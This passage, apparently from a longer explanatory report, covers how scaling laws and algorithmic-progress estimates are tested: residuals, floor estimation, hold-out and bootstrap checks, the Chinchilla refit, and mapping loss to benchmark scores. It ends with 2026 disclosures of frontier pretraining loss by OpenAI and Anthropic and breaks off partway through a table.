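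The rate of progress therefore depends on the method chosen for comparison. The MIT team considered a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with growing compute, and assumed they were always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers. Their efficiency grew by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but did not grow relative to ordinary transformers. Both figures are correct, but forecasters need the comparison with current methods to judge how much faster the next model's recipe will be.

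This is another form of the growing factor in the earlier algebra. The MIT paper cites Parker Whitfill's argument that correcting for the correlation between compute and measured efficiency could reduce one prominent estimate of past progress by about a factor of ten.

The distinction matters most if compute stops growing. A constant-multiplier model then predicts that effective compute will keep rising at the full rate of algorithmic progress, while a model with different exponents predicts that much of this progress will stop too.

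Forethought roughly estimates the difference using figures from an earlier version of the MIT study. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency doubled about every 7 months along the growing compute frontier (about 3.3 times a year), but only about every 13 months at a fixed 10^18 operations (about 1.9 times a year). Even the slower rate comes mostly from the single switch to transformers, so it is a poor guide to what researchers would find in the next few years at fixed compute.

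Some analyses of AI-driven research depend on this case. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better algorithms could sustain an acceleration in AI progress without any growth in training compute. They acknowledge that treating capability as the product of algorithms and compute is a mistake if new methods help large runs more than small ones.

Progress at fixed compute could still be fast even if gains depend on scale. Forethought points out that frontier runs may make useful methods easier to find, because a method worth little in a small experiment can have an obvious advantage in a large one. If compute stopped growing at a much higher level than today's, researchers might still have many such methods left to discover. Past progress at 10^18 operations is weak evidence of how many there would be.

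## Which tests reveal a missing factor or a coming plateau?

The experiments described so far exposed hidden factors by training new models. A forecaster more often has finished runs and a formula that fits them, and wants to know whether the formula omits a factor or progress is about to level off. Several checks can help, and most need little or no extra training.

### Patterns in the residuals

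A residual is the difference between a run's measured loss and the loss the fit predicts. When a formula has the right form and includes every factor that varied, the residuals look like random noise.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true loss is L = 1.80 + 0.80/C^0.15, and that a researcher fits a power law with no floor to runs at C = 1, 10 and 100. The smallest and largest runs land 0.4% above the fitted line, and the middle run lands 0.7% below it. The errors are small, but this high-low-high pattern is what a straight-line fit on log-log axes produces when the data curve upward. At C = 1,000,000, the fit predicts a loss of 1.57, which is 17% below the true value of 1.90.

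Plotting residuals in different ways can reveal different faults in a fit. A plot against compute can show that the formula omits a loss floor or a bend in the trend. A plot against both model size and data shows the saddle shape that marks an interaction between them. Sorting the residuals by dataset, optimiser or date can reveal a factor that the researcher recorded but left out of the formula.

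This test can miss a factor because the fit removes any pattern its own terms can reproduce, such as the effect of data quality that rises steadily with compute.

### High floor or shallow slope?

It is hard to tell whether a loss curve that flattens on log-log axes is close to its floor or has a much lower floor and a smaller exponent. In the table, the steep law is the invented one above, and the shallow law is L = 1.51 + 1.085/C^0.10. The researcher has runs only up to C = 100.

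| Compute C | Steep law, floor 1.80 | Shallow law, floor 1.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.600 | 2.595 |
| 10 | 2.366 | 2.372 |
| 100 | 2.201 | 2.195 |
| 1,000 | 2.084 | 2.054 |
| 10,000 | 2.001 | 1.942 |
| 100,000 | 1.942 | 1.853 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.901 | 1.783 |

The two laws stay within 0.3% of each other over the observed range, a gap about as large as the error of the best fits to real grids. Beyond that range, the shallow law reaches a loss of 1.85 at a compute of about 110,000, and the steep law reaches it at about 107 million. If compute grows fourfold a year, the two forecasts are about five years apart. The steep law never reaches a loss of 1.78.

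Three runs are enough to estimate a floor, but a small error in one loss can change the estimate substantially. Under the steep law, the first tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.234 and the next lowers it by 0.165, or 0.71 times as much. If every later drop is also 0.71 times the one before, the remaining drops add up to about 0.40, so the floor is 2.20 − 0.40 = 1.80. If slightly poor tuning raises the middle loss by 0.005, or 0.2%, the ratio becomes 0.75 and the estimated floor falls to 1.70. An error of the same size in the other direction gives a floor of 1.87.

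More runs reduce this error, but only slowly if they cover the same range. Lourie and colleagues conclude that floor estimates are unreliable until the loss starts to saturate, which limits their use as an early warning of a plateau.

A comparison of two transformer designs shows how much can depend on the floor. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale the signals passing through the network and can go before each processing step (pre-norm) or after it (post-norm). Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws for both designs to models of 4 and 34 million parameters and tested the laws at 134 million. Laws with a separate floor for each design extrapolated about as well as laws with a shared floor.

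The team then refitted both versions to all three sizes. With separate floors, the fits predict that post-norm overtakes pre-norm at scales beyond any they tested, while with a shared floor, pre-norm stays ahead. The team chose pre-norm, which scaled better near the data, was easier to tune, and is standard in the field. The fits alone could not have shown which is better at large scale.

### Holding out the largest runs

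Bryant and Liu and others used a more direct test, predicting the largest runs from the smaller ones. Zhao argues that a law is useful if it predicts held-out runs at the scale where people will make decisions, even if its formula is inelegant.

A researcher who picks the formula with the lowest held-out error has, in effect, fitted the held-out runs too. Lourie and colleagues avoided this by fitting laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, using models of 67 and 134 million to make choices about the method, and keeping the 268-million-parameter models for a final test. At that size, eight times the largest in the fit, the typical error was about 0.0045 bits per character. Small, well-tuned runs can therefore predict larger ones very accurately when the rest of the recipe stays fixed.

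In the same experiments, choosing the best settings separately for each combination of model size and data cut the squared error of predictions for the test models by 50%, and decaying the learning rate cut it by 98%. Six ways of counting parameters all gave reasonable laws. Forcing the size and data exponents to be equal slightly improved predictions for the test models but worsened them for the validation models, so results at a single held-out size can mislead.

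A hold-out test can reveal a wrong formula or a bend, but only up to the size of the largest run. In the invented example, holding out the run at C = 100 would not distinguish the steep law from the shallow one. A run at C = 1,000 might, since the two laws' predictions there differ by about 1.5%.

### Fitting the bends

Held-out runs also allow a fair comparison between formulas with different shapes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, made an early attempt to fit curves that change slope. With one bend, their formula is

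y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the input, such as the amount of training data, y is the error or loss, and a is the floor. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and y − a falls with exponent c₀. When x is far above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. The bend is at d, and f sets how sharp it is. If c₁ is negative, the fall slows after the bend. Each further bend adds another bracket with its own three constants.

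Caballero, Gupta and colleagues compared this formula with four simpler ones on published results. It extrapolated best on 69% of the image-classification tasks and 75% of the language tasks, while the runner-up was best on 14% and 10%.

For language-model pretraining loss, though, most of the improvement came from adding a floor. The comparison covered five language models of different sizes, each trained on increasing amounts of text. A power law without a floor had errors of 0.6% to 1.7% on the held-out runs. Adding a floor cut them to between 0.03% and 0.17%, and the formula with bends had errors of 0.04% to 0.10%. Bends mattered more for tasks whose curves change direction or speed, such as arithmetic.

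To choose the number of bends, Caballero and colleagues suggest setting aside the largest few of the runs available for fitting and keeping the number of bends that best predicts them. This works only if the runs already reach the bend. When they trained a small transformer to add four-digit numbers, its error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve only when the fit included runs with at least 720. In a noise-free simulation, the fit needed runs with at least 415 examples, so it had the same limit as the team's 2026 formula.

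This limit applies to plateaus too. If loss levels off because it is nearing its floor, each tenfold increase in compute gives a smaller gain than the last, so there is some warning. A plateau caused by a stalled hidden input may come without warning.

### How errors at the ends grow

Extrapolation also magnifies ordinary measurement errors, and Lourie and colleagues derive by how much. They start with a power law whose floor is known, so that the fit is a straight line on logarithmic axes. The line's prediction at any scale is then a weighted sum of the measured log losses. For K fitted scales, the weight on run j is

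h = 1/K + (u* − ū)(u_j − ū)/S

where u_j is the logarithm of the run's scale, u* is the logarithm of the scale to predict, ū is the average of the fitted values of u, and S is the sum of their squared distances from ū. If the measured log loss of run j is off by ε, the prediction is off by hε.

The table applies the formula to four model sizes that the team used, each about twice the one before. The larger targets show how the weights grow with distance.

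| Fitted model | Weight when predicting 67 million parameters | Weight at 268 million | Weight at about 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | −0.5 | −1.1 | −3.5 |
| 8 million | 0.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| 17 million | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 34 million | 1.0 | 1.6 | 4.0 |

A 1% error at 34 million parameters becomes an error of about 4% at 70 billion, the size of Chinchilla. Errors near the middle of the fitted range matter much less. Errors in the smallest models shift the prediction in the opposite direction, which is important because small models are the hardest to tune. If the smallest model's loss is 1% too high, the fitted line is too steep and the predicted loss at 70 billion is about 3.5% too low. Poor tuning at small scale therefore tends to make a forecast too optimistic.

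These weights describe a favourable case, because real fits also have to estimate the floor. Lourie and colleagues say such fits can behave in much the same way.

They use the result to work out how to divide a compute budget among scales. Trying more hyperparameter configurations brings the best measured loss closer to the best possible one, at a rate that depends on how many hyperparameters matter near the optimum. Fourteen random trials when one hyperparameter matters are about as good as 100 when two matter, or 858 when three do. In their example, there are four scales, each run uses four times as much compute as a run at the previous scale, and the target is one step beyond the largest. The best plan gives the largest scale about three times as much compute as the next largest, but fewer runs. The second-smallest scale gets almost nothing, because its weight is zero. Nobody has yet tested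 the plan in practice.

### Leaving out runs and resampling them

Leave-one-out and bootstrap tests measure how much the fitted numbers depend on the particular runs in the data. Many laws are published without a range for those numbers. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods give a single best estimate.

In a leave-one-out test, the researcher refits the formula without one run, predicts that run, and repeats this for every run. The test can expose a single run that controls the result, or constants that the data barely determine. Besides the unstable coefficients described earlier, Volkova and colleagues found that the floor for the SOAP optimiser averaged 2.00 with a standard deviation of 0.23. Yet the error on the left-out runs was only 2% to 41% larger than on the fitted ones. The curve still predicted well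 within the grid, where most left-out runs have close neighbours.

A bootstrap draws a new dataset of the same size from the existing runs, with replacement, so some runs appear several times and others not at all. The researcher refits the formula to thousands of such datasets and uses the spread of each constant's fitted values as its uncertainty. This measures the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of runs, assuming the formula is right.

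The best-known correction to a scaling-law fit involved a faulty bootstrap. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Tamay Besiroglu and other researchers at Epoch AI tried to reproduce the additive law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022. They did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs from a published chart, using each dot's position for model size and compute and its colour for loss, to within about 0.01. They excluded five runs with unusually high loss and very little data for their size, and fitted the other 240.

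The residuals showed the first problem. With the constants printed in the paper, they did not centre on zero. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which looks harmless but raises the predicted data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Using the unrounded constants closed most of the gap, but a proper refit was still clearly better:

| | Floor | Size exponent | Data exponent |
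|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 0.339 | 0.285 |
| Epoch AI refit | 1.817 | 0.348 | 0.366 |

The refit has a higher floor and a steeper data exponent, the same trade-off as in the invented example. For a billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the two sets of constants predict losses of 2.355 and 2.372, less than 1% apart, but the floors differ by about 7%.

The other problem was that Hoffmann and colleagues gave too narrow a range, 0.454 to 0.455, for the rate at which the best model size grows with compute. The Epoch AI team's bootstrap gave a range about 50 times as wide. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, a range as narrow as the published one would have needed about 600,000 runs.

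One of the original study's lead researchers later confirmed that the cause was averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This made the quantity being minimised so small that the curve-fitting program stopped before finding the best constants. In every bootstrap refit, the program also stopped early and the constants barely moved from their starting values, so the refits agreed closely and the result looked precise.

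Comparing methods could have caught the error. For a model like Chinchilla, the published additive law implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two methods in the same paper implied about 20, which is what Chinchilla used. The refit also gives about 20, so the correction supports the original advice on model size. For a much larger training run of 10^26 operations, however, the refit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

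The corrected range has limits too. The refit's floor has a standard error of 0.03, but including the five excluded runs raises the floor from 1.82 to 1.89, more than twice that error. A bootstrap misses this shift because it resamples only the runs the researcher included. It also misses the effect of choosing a different formula, which can move the floor much further.

### Varying two factors together

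None of these checks can separate two inputs that rose together, but a small planned experiment can. Take the earlier invented example in which reducible loss is 0.5/(qC)^0.10 and data quality q rises with compute. A developer's history contains only models trained with little compute on old data and models trained with much compute on new data. Training the missing combinations gives a full table:

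| | Old data, q = 1 | New data, q = 7.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute 1 | 0.500 | 0.406 |
| Compute 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.204 |

The historical runs, with losses of 0.500 and 0.204, give an exponent of 0.13. Each column gives the true exponent of 0.10, because compute alone halves the loss in both. If data quality and compute act independently, the smaller missing run, with new data and little compute, is enough to recover the true exponent. Adding the larger missing run, with old data and much compute, tests whether they act independently.

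A good test also keeps everything else the same between the compared runs. Lourie and colleagues gave pre-norm and post-norm models the same randomly drawn learning rates, batch sizes and other settings, so that differences in loss came from the architecture and not from luckier settings.

Sweeps that vary one factor at a time can miss how the position of a bend depends on the other factors. The 2026 formula from Caballero and colleagues allows for this dependence. For example, if larger models level off at larger amounts of data, a sweep over data at one model size shows the plateau only for that size, and a forecaster might wrongly apply it to every size.

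### Factors that leave no trace

If a factor never varied, the runs contain no information about its effect. Lourie and colleagues trained all their models on the same collection of educational web text, so their fits cannot show whether the exponents would change on other text. They limit their method to improving the model while the data stay fixed.

A factor that always moved with scale is more dangerous, because the fit can pass every test and the forecast can still fail. In the invented example, as long as data quality follows compute, the residuals are zero, a fit to the smaller runs predicts the largest one perfectly, removing or resampling runs doesn't change the fit, and a formula with a separate term for quality fits no better.

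In practice the two inputs are rarely perfectly correlated, which makes it a little easier to separate their effects. If the correlation between their logarithms is r, the standard error of the compute exponent is 1/√(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. That factor is about 2.3 at r = 0.9 and 7 at r = 0.99, so a developer would need about 50 times as many runs to make up for a correlation of 0.99.

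The same thing can happen in a carefully planned grid. Volkova and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each model size, but chose the other optimiser settings on their smallest model, with 50 million parameters, and reused them for the rest. If the best settings change with model size, the larger models are slightly worse tuned, and the fitted size exponent includes the effect of that tuning. Repeating the sweep of those settings on a few of the larger models would show whether this happened. Developers could check for a hidden data effect by training a large model on old text, but they have little commercial reason to do so.

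## How much does a good prediction of loss say about capability?

A fit that passes all of these checks still predicts only loss, but people usually want to know whether next year's model will fix software bugs or solve research problems. Forecasting capability requires another step, from predicted loss or compute to scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions and tasks.

### Turning loss into a score

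Forecasters often work in two stages. A scaling law gives the loss of the larger model, and a second curve, fitted to smaller models, converts loss into a score. In the most convenient case the score is a straight line in some transformation of the loss, for example

y = a·e^(cL) + b

where y is the score, L is the loss on a chosen validation text, and a, b and c are fitted numbers.

Converting a predicted loss into a capability score can magnify the error. As an invented example, suppose a score rises from 30% to 70% as loss falls from 2.0 to 1.9. A 1% error in the predicted loss, or 0.02, then becomes an 8-percentage-point error in the score. If scores also vary by about 6 points among models with the same loss, the typical combined error is about 10 points.

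Scores also have a lower and an upper limit, so a straight line can't describe them for long. Each question on MMLU, the exam-question benchmark on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, has four answer choices, so random guessing scores 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%.

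The second curve also depends on factors that a loss fit does not need to include. Two models with the same loss on web text may have been trained on very different amounts of mathematics, and the one trained on more will probably do better on a maths test. Results also depend on how the test is scored. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each step right with independent probability p, raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the share of completely correct answers from 11% to 35%. A test that gave credit for each step would show a rise from 80% to 90%.

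After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that solve a problem or that people prefer. The published loss normally describes the base model, before this later training, so it doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. Users can also let a model spend more computation on each answer, by writing out a long chain of reasoning or making several attempts, which raises its score without changing its loss.

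### Tasks that do not follow the trend

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) examined how scores on 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues changed as loss fell. Scores improved smoothly enough for a simple fit on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, the score got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or jumped after a long flat stretch. The 46 tasks include widely used tests such as BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a text).

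Researchers have no rule for choosing a common validation text when they compare models trained on different data, and the choice could reverse the comparison. On HellaSwag, models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and models trained on RedPajama, a broader mixture, followed the same curve when the team measured loss on C4. When it measured loss on computer code in 100 programming languages, the C4 models appeared much better at any given loss. On CoQA, which tests conversational question answering, the RedPajama models appeared better with loss measured on C4, and the C4 models appeared better with loss measured on code.

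The scores are the same in each of these plots. The likely explanation for the difference is that C4 contains little code, so models trained on it have a high loss on code regardless of their reading ability. Changing the validation text therefore shifts their points along the loss axis, which makes a different set of models look better.

How researchers run an experiment also matters. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared ten tasks that appear in both Gadre and colleagues' study and a 2025 study by Magnusson and colleagues, measuring all the models' loss on C4. Three tasks followed different trends in the two studies. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in the earlier study but improved cleanly in the later one. The earlier study gave the models fewer answer choices, among other differences.

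BoolQ showed no trend in the later study only because the study's models, which had between 20 million and 1 billion parameters, covered too narrow a range of loss. Some of the 61% of irregular tasks may be irregular for a similar reason, and a wider or more careful experiment would then recover a trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho limit their conclusion to current practice, and they drew on only two projects, which may share biases. A forecaster can also manage without a prediction for every task. Gadre and colleagues had found that the average error across their tasks was nearly a straight line in loss on a logarithmic scale, so the average was much more regular than the error on most individual tasks.

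### Fitting scores directly to compute

A team at Apple skipped the loss stage altogether. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained 130 models, with up to 17 billion parameters and 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks covering general knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. At a fixed 20 tokens per parameter, they fitted

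−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy as a fraction, C is training compute, and A and α are separate numbers for each benchmark. The formula is an ordinary power law, applied to the logarithm of accuracy. With invented values of A = 2.30 and α = 0.30, it gives an S-shaped curve:

| Compute C | −log Q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 75% |
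| 10,000 | 0.15 | 86% |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 93% |

For multiple-choice tests, the team first rescaled accuracy so that random guessing scores zero. With four choices, for example, a raw score of 70% becomes (0.70 − 0.25)/0.75 = 60%.

The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6×10^21 operations and used it to predict held-out runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over the 12 benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The formula with one bend from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* had an average error of 2.5 points, and each formula did better on six of the benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues also found that their direct fit extrapolated better than the two-stage procedure, in which the errors of both stages compound.

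This result is compatible with the 39% because the two studies tested different things. Krajewski and colleagues trained every model with one recipe, used one format for each benchmark, and dropped any run that scored within 5 points of guessing. Dropping those runs is reasonable because scores near chance are mostly noise, but it means the formula can't forecast performance on a task where every affordable model is still guessing. Lourie, Hu and Cho included such tasks. The Apple result therefore supports forecasts for a developer who keeps the recipe and already sees some success on the benchmark. Those forecasts also cover only a short period, since a 6.7-fold increase in compute takes about 16 months if compute grows fourfold a year.

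The fit with separate terms for size and data did slightly better. It has the Chinchilla form without a floor, −log Q = A/N^α + B/D^β. Its average error on held-out runs was 1.8 points, and some of those runs used 160 tokens per parameter, a higher ratio than any in the fit. Leaving out the floor implies that unlimited training would produce perfect accuracy, which can't be right for a benchmark with faulty questions. The team offers a version with a lower ceiling on accuracy, but a forecaster then has to estimate that ceiling, which poses the same difficulty as estimating the floor of the loss.

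Predicting loss first still has one advantage over predicting scores directly from compute. Lourie, Hu and Cho cite several studies in which models with equal loss tended to get equal scores, even when they differed in size and training data. A curve that predicts scores from loss may therefore still hold after a change in the ratio of tokens to parameters that would require refitting a curve based on compute alone.

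The Apple team also measured one form of extra computation at use. On coding problems they gave each model k attempts and counted a problem as solved if any attempt passed. Their formula can be written as

−log Q = A·C^α·k^(β + δ log C)

Here α and the exponent on k are negative, because compute and attempts both raise the pass rate. The two factors interact because the exponent on k contains log C, and extra attempts helped more when the model had more training compute. A forecaster who measured the value of extra attempts on small models and applied it unchanged to a large one would predict too low a score. On held-out runs, the formula had an average error of 2.8 points on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The measurement covers only part of what thinking time does, because it uses several independent attempts rather than one long chain of reasoning and assumes that a test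 can pick out the correct attempt.

### The best score a compute budget has bought

Both of these studies examined models under experimental control. Forecasters more often have to use published models, which come from many developers and have been treated in many different ways after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5,000 existing evaluations of models and about 2,000 new ones, on six benchmarks. Most of the models were further-trained variants of a smaller number of base models.

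For each benchmark, they estimated the score that 98% of models with a given pretraining compute fall below, and fitted this boundary with an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute. At 10^24 operations, the boundary is 83% on IFEval (which tests whether a model follows instructions exactly), 54% on the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, and 42% on GPQA (a set of graduate-level science questions). The boundary estimates what good post-training has achieved at that compute, so a forecaster needn't model the many badly trained models.

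To check whether the boundary held over time, the team divided the leaderboard's open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025. They fitted the boundary on one period and counted how many of the next period's models fell below it. If the boundary held, the share would again be 98%. On four of the six benchmarks, it stayed within 2 percentage points of that. On the maths problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models scored above the boundary, and the maths boundary kept moving up at fixed compute.

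This test is easier than it sounds because each later period lasted three months and the team compared only models within the range of compute used for the fit. It tested whether the boundary holds over time, but not whether it extrapolates beyond that range. Across all benchmarks and periods, the boundary's average calibration error was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a flat line that ignored compute, so accounting for compute reduces the error, but less than the word "boundary" suggests.

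The maths result fits Zhang and colleagues' comparison of base models with the boundary. Base models already came close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies heavily on knowledge, but scored far below it on maths and instruction following. Post-training therefore contributes much more to some scores than to others, and the boundary reflects both pretraining compute and the best post-training of its period. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind of recipe could raise the boundary at fixed compute. Their method would detect this only after developers had released the improved models, when more models than expected scored above the boundary.

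### Agent benchmarks

Scores are even harder to forecast for agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task over many steps. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) covers three agent benchmarks: SWE-Bench for fixing software bugs, Cybench for cybersecurity, and RE-Bench for machine-learning research.

The published forecasts predict agent scores in two steps. They first predict a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, and then predict the benchmark score from the rating. Chatbot Arena asks people which of two models gave the better answer and turns the votes into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. A forecaster could instead fit agent scores directly to compute or release date, but the two-step method makes sense when few models have agent scores and many have ratings, because the trend in ratings is then fitted to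 much more data. Like the loss-based procedure, it also adds a second source of error, and the models whose answers people prefer in conversation may not be the best at fixing bugs.

Release date combines more factors than any other predictor, since it stands for compute, data, algorithms and post-training at once. Apollo Research does separate one factor, giving a low forecast and a high one according to how much effort developers put into the agent's prompts, tools and surrounding software. Reporting two curves is a simple way to show a factor's effect when nobody can predict its value.

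### Equal loss, unequal capability

The clearest evidence from frontier models is in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026). Jared Kaplan, chief science officer at Anthropic and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, was responding to Pachocki's proposal that AI companies agree on development limits based partly on loss. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but argues that it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

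He compared loss with a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The best-known is Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), and Anthropic has its own internal version. The figures below appear in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account of the post.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
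| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies measure loss on different text and in different units, so the 0.9 and the 0.28 are not comparable. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configuration. Comparisons within one company are safer. Among OpenAI's models, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, though its loss was only 0.2% lower. The three Claude models gained 10.5 points with no visible change in loss.

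Kaplan attributes such gains to large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI used it to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering, so these models use more computation per answer than GPT-4o. The table can't separate the effects of the training and the longer reasoning, and they may not be separable, since the training is what makes long reasoning useful.

GPT-4.5 is the opposite case, a larger model without that kind of reasoning training. It had a lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less. As Kaplan points out, a limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

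GPT-4.5 is not evidence that loss has no effect, however. Compared with GPT-4o, which also lacked reasoning training, it had a loss 0.028 lower and scored 10 points more. The four OpenAI models thus fill three cells of a two-by-two table:

| | Without reasoning training | With reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss about 0.90 | 127 (GPT-4o) | 149 (o3) |
| Loss about 0.88 | 137 (GPT-4.5) | no model |

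If the two gains were additive, a model with GPT-4.5's loss and o3's later training would have scored about 159. If reinforcement learning works better on a stronger base model, it would have scored higher. The published numbers aren't enough to tell which is true.

Loss can also change for reasons that have little to do with the final product. Kaplan gives examples of choices that would worsen the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning, such as a different decay of the learning rate at the end of pretraining, an extra training objective, or a mismatch in the format of the evaluation text. He raises them because a company under a limit would have an incentive to make them. Even if the company made them innocently, they would mislead an outsider forecasting capability from the published loss.

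thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so most of the company's progress came after pretraining. This comparison may be flawed, because OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the published losses may not correct for that.

The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that frontier progress on Epoch AI's index roughly doubled its pace in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but that only OpenAI's models sped up. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up in late 2025. The post suggests that large-scale reinforcement learning caused both and reached Anthropic later. The data are sparse, and others attribute the second speed-up to coding agents that help with AI development. Still, a factor is easier to identify when it reaches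 two companies at different times than when it reaches every company at once, and a forecast fitted to only one of the two companies would have missed it.

### Does loss still show where new abilities appear?

Pachocki had conceded much of this twelve days before Kaplan's post. OpenAI's account lists as a weakness of log-perplexity that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering log-perplexity. He defends the measure by arguing that pretraining creates abilities that later training draws out. GPT-3.5, at a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could benefit from writing out its reasoning, and seeing this led OpenAI to develop reasoning models. On this view, o1 became more capable than GPT-4o at the same loss by building on an ability that the base model already had in a weaker form.

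The same account links losses below 0.8 to powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year before the groundbreaking results began, with a model whose loss was about 0.76. Pachocki expects further abilities to appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, but he does not know what they will be.

The sequence is striking, but it is weak evidence that loss can predict capability. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so the thresholds were identified afterwards. The models below 0.8 also came later than the others and had more advanced reinforcement learning, so loss was one of several things that changed. A cleaner test would compare base models with different losses after the same later training and with the same thinking time.

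Anthropic's 2026 models come closer to that, because one company produced them within a few months. 机器之心 reports loss and index scores for seven of them, four released and three internal. From Fable 5 to the internal model of November, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.225 and the index rose from 169.9 to 186.3. Ranking the seven by loss gives the same order as ranking them by score, except that one neighbouring pair is swapped. Later training presumably improved over those months too, so loss alone explains less than the match suggests. Still, the match shows that loss and capability can move together again after two years in which they often did not.

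The same drop in loss does not always come with the same gain in capability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before, but the capability index did not speed up by nearly as much (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

Open-weight models allow a rough estimate of the size of the omitted part, because outsiders can measure their loss. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of their base models on text newer than any of the models' training data, corrected it for differences between tokenisers, and fitted the ECI score as a linear function of that loss and the release date.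 Together, loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in scores.

At a fixed loss, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total, so about 52% of the progress did not depend on lower loss. If the same were true at the leading companies, holding loss constant would at most halve the speed of progress. The result barely changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text, code or other material, which partly addresses the concern that OpenAI's use of its own code distorts its curve.

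Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models. The split between loss and release date is also uncertain, because the newer of the 19 models tend to have lower loss. Release date is also a proxy for everything outside pretraining, including better reinforcement learning and longer thinking. The yearly rate may also vary. All 19 were reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the jump that came with the introduction of reasoning. Between GPT-4o and o3, OpenAI gained 22 points on Anthropic's version of the index in about a year, roughly three times Ivanov's rate, with almost no change in loss.

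## What explains the 2026 break in the frontier loss trend?

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. The loss falls slowly for about three years and then steeply from early 2026. The post gives one number per model, without the model's training compute, amount of text or recipe, so a fit to the curve omits all three factors. Several different combinations of changes in these factors could produce the same curve, and they lead to very different forecasts.

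### The published series

The series covers 13 base models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own codebase. Pachocki chose this text because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its pretraining. He acknowledges that a different choice could change the results. GPT-2 and GPT-3, for example, would look worse on code than their general abilities would suggest, because of their training data.

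OpenAI gives approximate values for a few models in the text of its post. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report by IT之家 on Kaplan's reply, gives more exact values for others.

| Model | Release | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (ChatGPT) | November 2022 | about 0.99 |
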